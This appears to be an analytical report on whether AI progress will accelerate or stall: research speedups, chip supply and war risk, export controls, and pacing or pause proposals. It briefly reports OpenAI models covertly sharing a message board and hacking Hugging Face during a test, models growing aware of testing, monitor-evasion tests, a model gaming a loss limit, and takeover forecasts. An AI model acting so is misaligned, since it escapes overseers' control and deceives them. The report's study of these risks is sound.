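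Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to estimate how well labour replaces experiments. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. A company could get a much better answer by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams receive, but as Cunningham and colleagues note, that would be expensive.

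### How much faster must researchers work to double progress?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. She works backward from that to find how much AI must be helping the company's researchers if AI caused the speedup.

She assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Better algorithms must then supply all the extra progress, so they have to improve more than twice as fast. The required factor is

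2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ growth rate of algorithmic efficiency),

with both growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts it at about 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 because the speedup might be smaller than METR thinks, or only partly due to AI. If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, the factor is 3.4, slightly above her range. If algorithms improve 10x a year, a recent estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it is 2.7.

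She next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that *σ* is 1. Doubling labour alone then multiplies effort by only the square root of two. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the doubled pace. She guesses that after several months at that pace, researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive to sustain it. This is as though everyone at Anthropic had ten days to work for every day that passed outside, which she stresses is different from giving each researcher a team of ten.

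Her result is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, but it depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 16 times the labour if labour accounted for a third of research effort, but only 4 times if it accounted for two-thirds. Others have reached quite different figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a 5-fold speedup of researchers would double overall progress, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic itself thought that doubling progress would take a speedup of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it was then seeing. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold speedup is too small to explain METR's finding, and something else must have caused much of the acceleration.

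Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires AI to keep taking over more of the research.

### How much research AI does now

In September, Anthropic published an estimate of AI's share of its research and development work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated AI's contribution on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

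Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own model rated the work, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact level.

Even if the quarter of the work that AI leads now took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If researchers really are 10 times as productive, most of the gain must come from work that people and AI do together.

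AI can also help by choosing better experiments, which would directly relieve a compute shortage. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of 2.

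Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If Opus 5.5 were as skilled at all of a company's research, it would be as valuable as having more than twice the compute for experiments.

However, the models' final scores on the tasks show no such acceleration and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be true if extra compute adds little to a score that is already high, because a slightly better score then counts as a large saving in compute. This makes the three-month doubling time a poor guide to how fast AI's research ability is growing. The tasks were also small, with a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip, and skill at choosing small experiments might not transfer to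 frontier training runs.

TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, but a research leader also has to decide which problems are worth the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Safety proposals are unusually hard to judge, so models may do better at choosing research that makes AI more capable. Still, the gap suggests that AI is better at carrying out a research plan than at picking one.

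### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but argues that each further gain takes more effort and exponentially more resources. He also saw no sign of acceleration as of September, though METR's November report has since weakened this part of his case. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

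Naam draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is less pessimistic than Naam's. They multiply three quantities. The first is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, which they put at about 1%. The second is how much research effort rises with each point that AI gains on the ECI, Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third is how many ECI points a given improvement in algorithms adds, about 6.5 for each unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The product must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or human labour, so each ECI point must increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

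To estimate the actual figure, they took a 4-fold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a speedup of about 9% a point, so the loop would need to be nearly twice as strong. They think the 4-fold figure is too high, and point out that speeding up staff raises total research effort by less, because research also needs compute. If labour accounts for half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, a 4-fold speedup only doubles effort. Each point then adds about 4%, and the loop would need to be about three and a half times as strong, which is closer to Naam's estimate.

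An average over 16 points could understate AI's recent effect, though, because AI was of little use to researchers at the start of that period. If nearly all the 4-fold speedup came in the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold before any adjustment for compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

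Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises a similar dispute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from weak to superhuman within a few years, because both fields have many results that a computer can check. Patel's comparison works well for making training code run faster, but less well for deciding which abilities a model lacks or for judging an idea that can only be tested with a huge training run.

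AI may therefore speed up some parts of research and leave others almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress leaps and then slows again. If AI eliminates almost all the work in one half of a computation but can't improve the other half, the whole computation becomes only about twice as efficient. The gains could also be concentrated in mathematics, coding and other checkable work, in which case AI would get much better at improving AI without getting much closer to AGI.

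### What the speedup at Anthropic rules out

METR's report persuaded Davidson that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. It changed his view less on whether progress will then keep accelerating, which he says could still go either way.

He does think the report rules out strong compute bottlenecks. If compute were a strong bottleneck, the slowest-growing input would set the pace, so extra labour would have achieved almost nothing while compute kept growing at its old rate. But Anthropic's progress doubled. This is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero, as long as AI caused the speedup. The evidence is much weaker if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's reasoning training. Davidson replies that anyone who accepts the faster progress must think at least one stage of the loop is stronger than it seemed. But a company can also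 speed up by copying a method its rival has already found, without any stage being stronger.

Even if AI did cause the speedup, a bottleneck could appear later. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, but compute has a weight of 0.24 in the formula for research effort and labour has 0.76. Ten times the labour then raises effort 3.2-fold, as in Cotra's calculation. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 10-fold under her assumptions but only 4-fold under these. With 1,000 times, it rises 32-fold and 4.2-fold. Anthropic's experience so far can't show which assumptions are right, because both sets give the same result at today's level of AI help.

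With a ceiling like that, automating AI research would do little to prevent a hardware stall. If a 1% rise in effort eventually improves algorithms by 1%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a permanent 4.2-fold increase in effort would eventually make algorithms 4.2 times as efficient. That is only 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about six months of progress at the 2026 rate. Progress would speed up for a while and then fall back to a pace set by compute. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without continuing acceleration, but a boost of that size would not last under a ceiling this low.

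If the ceiling is much higher or doesn't exist, AI systems that do research could make up for slow compute growth for many years. Companies have some time before they find out whether this works, because compute is still growing quickly and the slowdown isn't due until around 2028 to 2032. If AI takes over most AI research before then, research will have both AI labour and a growing supply of chips. Hardware could then cause a long stall only if AGI were too far away to reach even with both.

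## Could a war or a trade cut-off halt the supply of chips?

The hardware slowdown that forecasters expect from around 2028 would be gradual, with factories still making more chips every year, but a war could cut production within days. 80,000 Hours (2025) lists a great-power war among the events that could make bottlenecks arrive sooner, but most AI forecasts leave it out. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that even the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts don't mention a conflict over Taiwan.

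### Where the supply chain narrows

Making an advanced AI chip requires a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. TSMC uses them to make logic dies, mostly in Taiwan, and joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) considers whether dependence on ASML could deter a war over Taiwan.

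| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | 10 years or more |
| Most advanced logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90% | 2 to 15 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all | 1 to 3 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Two of three suppliers | 4 to 5 years |

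The share for logic comes from *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). The replacement times are much less certain. ASML took about two decades to turn its research into machines for mass production, but a rival could probably go faster now that the method is known to work. For memory, the table gives the usual time to build a new chip factory. The packaging figure is a guess based on how quickly TSMC expanded its lines after the shortage of early 2025.

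The essay on Taiwan cites two estimates for logic chips. One is that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months. The other is that world output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Both could be roughly right, because a rival could match TSMC's best chips in small numbers long before it matched TSMC's volume.

### What the war on Iran did to chip supply

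In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), this blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and chip factories need helium to cool wafers.

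Epoch AI predicted in April that chip output would hold up, because chipmakers could outbid other buyers for power and helium. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by only about 70%. If chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium, as one estimate suggests, the two-thirds of supply still on sale was almost three times what they needed.

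The helium shortage affecting chipmakers continued into November, when Marketplace (2026) still put the loss at about 30% of world supply in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. China restricted its helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026) takes as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to continue, in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*. Asian buyers have turned to American helium, as Yu (2026) reports in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*.

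Even so, Epoch AI's prediction seems to have held. Growth in the world's AI computing capacity shows no statistically significant slowdown, and AI companies' demand for memory chips explains the current chip shortage better than helium supply does.

During the war, Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy a gigawatt-scale site under construction there for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, so the damage to AI was small. But a larger war could destroy installed chips as well as halt the supply of new ones.

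### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

Chipmakers can switch to another helium supplier, but they can't replace TSMC because nobody else sells what it makes. In a blockade, finished chips would stop leaving Taiwan at once. The factories would probably shut down soon afterwards, because they depend on imported materials and foreign maintenance (Fortune, 2023) and Taiwan imports its gas by sea. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that the supply chain is resilient (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). Taiwan has coped with losing gas from the Gulf, but a full blockade would cut off gas from every supplier.

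If a blockade shut down chip factories, they could restart when it ended. An invasion would probably destroy many factories. If China captured some intact, it would still need TSMC's engineers and foreign suppliers to cooperate, and according to the essay on Taiwan, the engineers would probably cooperate little.

Plants outside Taiwan could replace more of the lost supply of AI logic chips than their size suggests. Vision of Humanity put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 92% around 2023, leaving 8% elsewhere. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced capacity in 2025, so if they outbid phone and PC makers for the whole 8%, they could keep about two-thirds of their 2025 supply. This comparison is loose because the two figures may define "advanced" differently and AI companies now want far more chips than they did in 2025. Designers would also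 need time to adapt their chips to another manufacturer's process. Packaging would be the worse problem at first, because so little of it happens outside Taiwan.

The United States is trying to build chip plants that could replace Taiwan's if supply is cut off. President Trump expects the country to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* casts doubt on whether the new plants will come soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water. Finviz, summarising a New York Times report, puts the projected American share at only about 10%, even with $200 billion of planned spending by 2030. It also cites a 2022 industry study that found a blockade of Taiwan could cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. Losses on that scale would leave investors with much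 less money for data centres anywhere.

### The odds of a war over Taiwan

According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, because an anti-corruption purge has set back China's military and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They expect the danger to rise after the election if the ruling party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

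The available forecasts predate this reassessment. The essay on Taiwan quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market. The other figures, from October 2025, come from the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* on the forecasting site Metaculus (casens, 2022).

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
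| Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 12% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% |

The figures for 2027 now look too high, but that is little reason to worry less about later years. By Manifold's numbers, if China hasn't invaded by the end of 2027, the chance that it will in the following two years is (37 − 22) ÷ (100 − 22), or 19%. The blockade forecasts deserve less weight because they came from only 88 people.

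### Three years without new chips

Suppose a war leaves an AI company with its present chips and no new ones for three years. If training compute normally grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, the company would have gained 3.4 factors of ten of effective compute in that time. Algorithms alone give it 3 × 0.48 = 1.4. It is then about 2 factors of ten behind, and at the normal speed of 1.13 a year it has lost

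1.96 ÷ 1.13 = 1.7 years.

This assumes that researchers find improvements just as fast when the stock of chips is fixed, but in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model they slow down. If the parameter *b*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1 (chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy), algorithmic efficiency grows linearly instead of exponentially. After three years it reaches 1 + 3 × ln 3 = 4.3 times its starting level, instead of 27 times.

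| What happens to algorithms | Gain with new chips (factors of ten) | Gain without | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep improving 3x a year | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 years |
| They slow because experiments can't grow | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 years |
| AI researchers keep them improving 9x a year | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 years |

In the middle case, the delay keeps growing after deliveries resume, approaching three years, because the company has already used up the improvements it could find with small experiments.

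The company could shorten the delay by about half a year by quadrupling the share of its chips used for its largest training run, but this would leave fewer chips for customers and experiments. Breakdowns matter less, adding about six weeks to the delay if a tenth of the company's chips failed each year.

A three-year cut-off would therefore delay AI development rather than stall it, unless AGI was already most of a decade away. Whether ten years without new chips would stall it depends on how well researchers can keep improving algorithms without more compute. Algorithms improving 3x a year would still supply 4.8 factors of ten in that time, but if they slowed as in the middle case, they would supply only 1.1.

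### Export controls slow China more than the frontier

A government can also cut off chips without a war. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but its policy has shifted. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have extended licensing to the whole world, then announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register.

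Chinese companies could still use better chips by renting them in other countries. The November 2026 rule is meant to close that route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far too few for a frontier training run. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,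 with an exception for American companies.

Controls like these can slow Chinese developers a great deal without delaying AGI, because the date depends on whoever builds it first. If an American company were due to succeed in 2032 and a Chinese one nine months later, doubling the Chinese company's remaining time would not change when AGI first arrived. The controls may even speed up the leading developers slightly. While memory is scarce, a chip that China can't buy goes to someone else, and the January rule barred chipmakers from diverting factory capacity away from American customers.

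Trade cut-offs could slow frontier AI development indirectly, by making war more likely. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. China would also lose less by doing so if it no longer used TSMC itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop local companies from having advanced chips made abroad. But it also notes that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before language models became important, so chips may not weigh much in a decision to attack.

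### Does war slow technology or speed it up?

People who expect war to speed up AI are usually thinking of the atomic bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The government gave the project about $2 billion and first claim on scarce materials. When copper ran short, it lent the project thousands of tons of silver from the Treasury for magnet coils.

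Rubber is a closer comparison to chips. In 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government paid for synthetic rubber plants and got rival companies to share what they knew. By the end of the war, synthetic rubber met most American demand. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American firms could build the plants. A new chip factory needs Dutch machines and engineers with years of practice, so replacing TSMC would take much longer, even with enough money.

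A government could quickly pool the chips that already exist. Suppose the leading company has a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a wartime project takes control of half. The project gets a fivefold increase at once, or 0.7 factors of ten, but no new chips after that. If algorithms improve 3x a year with or without the project, it stays ahead of the peacetime trend for about 13 months, by which time both would have gained 1.2 factors of ten. Losing Taiwan could therefore bring AGI forward if the peacetime trend would reach it within those 13 months, and would delay it if AGI is further away. If the war is somewhere else and chips keep arriving, as they did during the war on Iran, state money should speed AI up for as long as it lasts.

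A delay caused by war might not make AI any safer. According to the essay on Taiwan, a conflict in which leaders had noticed AGI would probably bring secret projects and attacks on data centres, with little room for safety research. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger forecast that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They attribute 0.6 of those points to AI and biological risks together.

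Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether AI had stalled. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed that the research was continuing in secret, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

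## Could a moratorium or an agreed slowdown halt progress?

Governments or companies could also stop AI development deliberately. A moratorium would halt it by law, treaty or agreement among companies, while "pacing" would only slow it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July, and Google announced its first Gemini models in December.

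Companies made conditional promises instead. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. It retained a weaker promise to delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

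Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier versions set it at two years' worth of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic kept training new models after July, when, in METR's view, it had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

### Pressure from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about preparing to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the letter as a starting point. Many people grew more alarmed soon afterwards. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that could all use what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

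In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some said training should stop, while others discussed keeping future models for internal use. A company that did the latter could still use its hidden model to build the next one, though progress would appear to stall from outside because public models would stop improving.

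At the end of November, Anthropic slowed its own AI development slightly. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Dario Amodei wants a law that would extend the 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days.

During such waits, researchers can keep using the old model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. If AI's usefulness to researchers doubled every six months, a 14-day wait would leave them with tools about 5% less useful than the best available, and a 90-day wait with tools 29% less useful. That would slow progress but come nowhere near stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

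### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. They would agree on a limit and not cross it until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. Then they would set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field would agree to common limits.

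Pachocki expects models with a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 to have transformative new abilities, and also to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at its 2026 pace, so a limit at 0.70 would start to restrict it almost immediately.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 760. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of about 0.58. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this.

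Cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its measured loss is infinite and it never reaches the limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was cheating or a real improvement.

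Kaplan supports sharing loss data but objects that setting a minimum allowed loss doesn't cap ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the supporting figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse (higher) loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A minimum of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

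Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica notes that companies could also use the time to find better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that a loss cap could at most halve the pace of progress, if closed models behave like the open ones he measured. Halving the pace would double the time to AGI, producing a ten-year stall only if AGI was already at least five years away.

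Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results. These measures assess the dangers more directly, but a company can take the first two only once the model exists, so those two are better suited to deciding whether to use a model than whether to train it. Researchers can forecast loss before a training run begins, which is an advantage for a rule meant to prevent that run.

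Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's frontier AI law. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many planned rules assumed better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods.

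### Limits on research

A company could instead limit the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their chips, let auditors verify the reports, and spend no more than 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. In the paper's example of an unrestricted company, that share is 64%. Companies would use most of the freed chips to serve customers, which would reduce the financial loss.

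Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A longer delay is hard to achieve this way because the cap is a percentage of a growing total. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if a company's total compute grows 2.5x a year, its research compute returns to the original level in about 19 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

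elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare this cap with longer versions of Anthropic's 14-day wait, and with a freeze on using models above a certain ability for AI research. They slightly prefer the cap because it slows research at once, but would ideally combine them. Waiting periods become more valuable later, as AI does more of the work.

Some people would prepare limits now and apply them only if needed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as building applications. IFP doubts that anyone yet knows how much automation will speed up AI, but thinks the possible harm justifies some preparation.

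### Calls for a full pause

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even the forecaster with the shortest timelines among them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

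The AI Futures Project would ideally have the whole industry pause, followed by an international agreement. It argues that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. It suggests that the American government could begin by forbidding companies to improve their frontier models, including internal ones, and enforce this by making them use all their compute to run existing models. This rule would be easier to check than a limit on some research, because inspectors would not have to judge which experiments make AI more capable.

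Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, also called for a pause in November. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI is on course to progress very rapidly and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better. Such a pause would have no fixed length and could become a stall if alignment proved very hard.

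The case for acting now depends heavily on these forecasts, which people revised in response to one report with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and says a plan should still work if the crucial events come later. A pause prompted by a warning of AI takeover within a year might lose support if two years passed without anything dramatic happening. Supporters could credit the pause, but they would find that hard to prove.

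### Checking compliance

Governments can monitor compute more easily than ideas. Sastry and Heim (2024) argue that AI chips are easy to detect and count, and that a regulator can deny people access to them, partly because so few companies make them. An authority could keep a register of chips, inspect large data centres and require cloud companies to identify their customers.

Counting the chips doesn't show how they are used, though. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of pacing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs audited records of their use. A company could evade even a rule against using new models for research by running them on chips that nobody monitors.

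*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of their proposal, describes how such records would work. A company logs each job with the chips it used, the hours, the user, the model and the data. Auditors check the log and separate research that improves AI's abilities from everything else. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would fail once companies had a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company capped at 15% for this research might be using 21%. This is accurate enough to enforce a slowdown but might not be for a total ban, because 6% of a large company's chips could still support a good deal of research.

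Anthropic has begun publishing some of the necessary figures, including how it divides its compute, and plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have. The evaluators would need freedom to report what they find, because a rival government would be unlikely to accept a report as heavily redacted as METR's.

A long moratorium would also become harder to enforce, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to violate it. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year for ten years, a training run that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.7 × 10²¹. One H100 chip, doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish it in seven weeks. That scenario is too extreme, since researchers would make slower progress without large experiments and many improvements work only at large scale. If algorithms improved only 12-fold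 over the decade, the run would need about 2,700 H100s for three months. A regulator might find those, but would have to watch thousands of fairly small data centres as well as a few giant ones.

### Would the United States and China agree?

Neither government supports a halt. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

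China has called for international rules and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but it is also pushing companies to adopt AI throughout the economy under its "AI Plus" plan. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them build trust but would not restrict AI development.

A freeze would affect the United States and China differently. American companies have better models and more chips, so China would be agreeing to stay in second place, while the United States would worry that China was catching up in secret. Amodei wants Washington to both negotiate on safety and keep its export controls. Doing both makes sense for the United States, but it gives China a reason to suspect that safety is an excuse for holding it back.

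The United States could still slow down alone. The AI Futures Project argues that this would slow China too. It probably would to some extent, because a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down, but the effect should fade as China closes the gap. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Ten years of precautions would require an enormous lead.

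### Technologies that people have held back

Scientists and governments have restrained promising technologies before. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, and after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 they moved towards resuming them under safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and they gave up little by waiting several months.

Arms treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme until the country collapsed. Nuclear treaties have done better, partly because inspectors can measure uranium and seismographs can detect large underground tests. AI chips are fairly easy to count, much as uranium is easy to measure, but finding out what they compute is harder, more like inspecting a biology laboratory.

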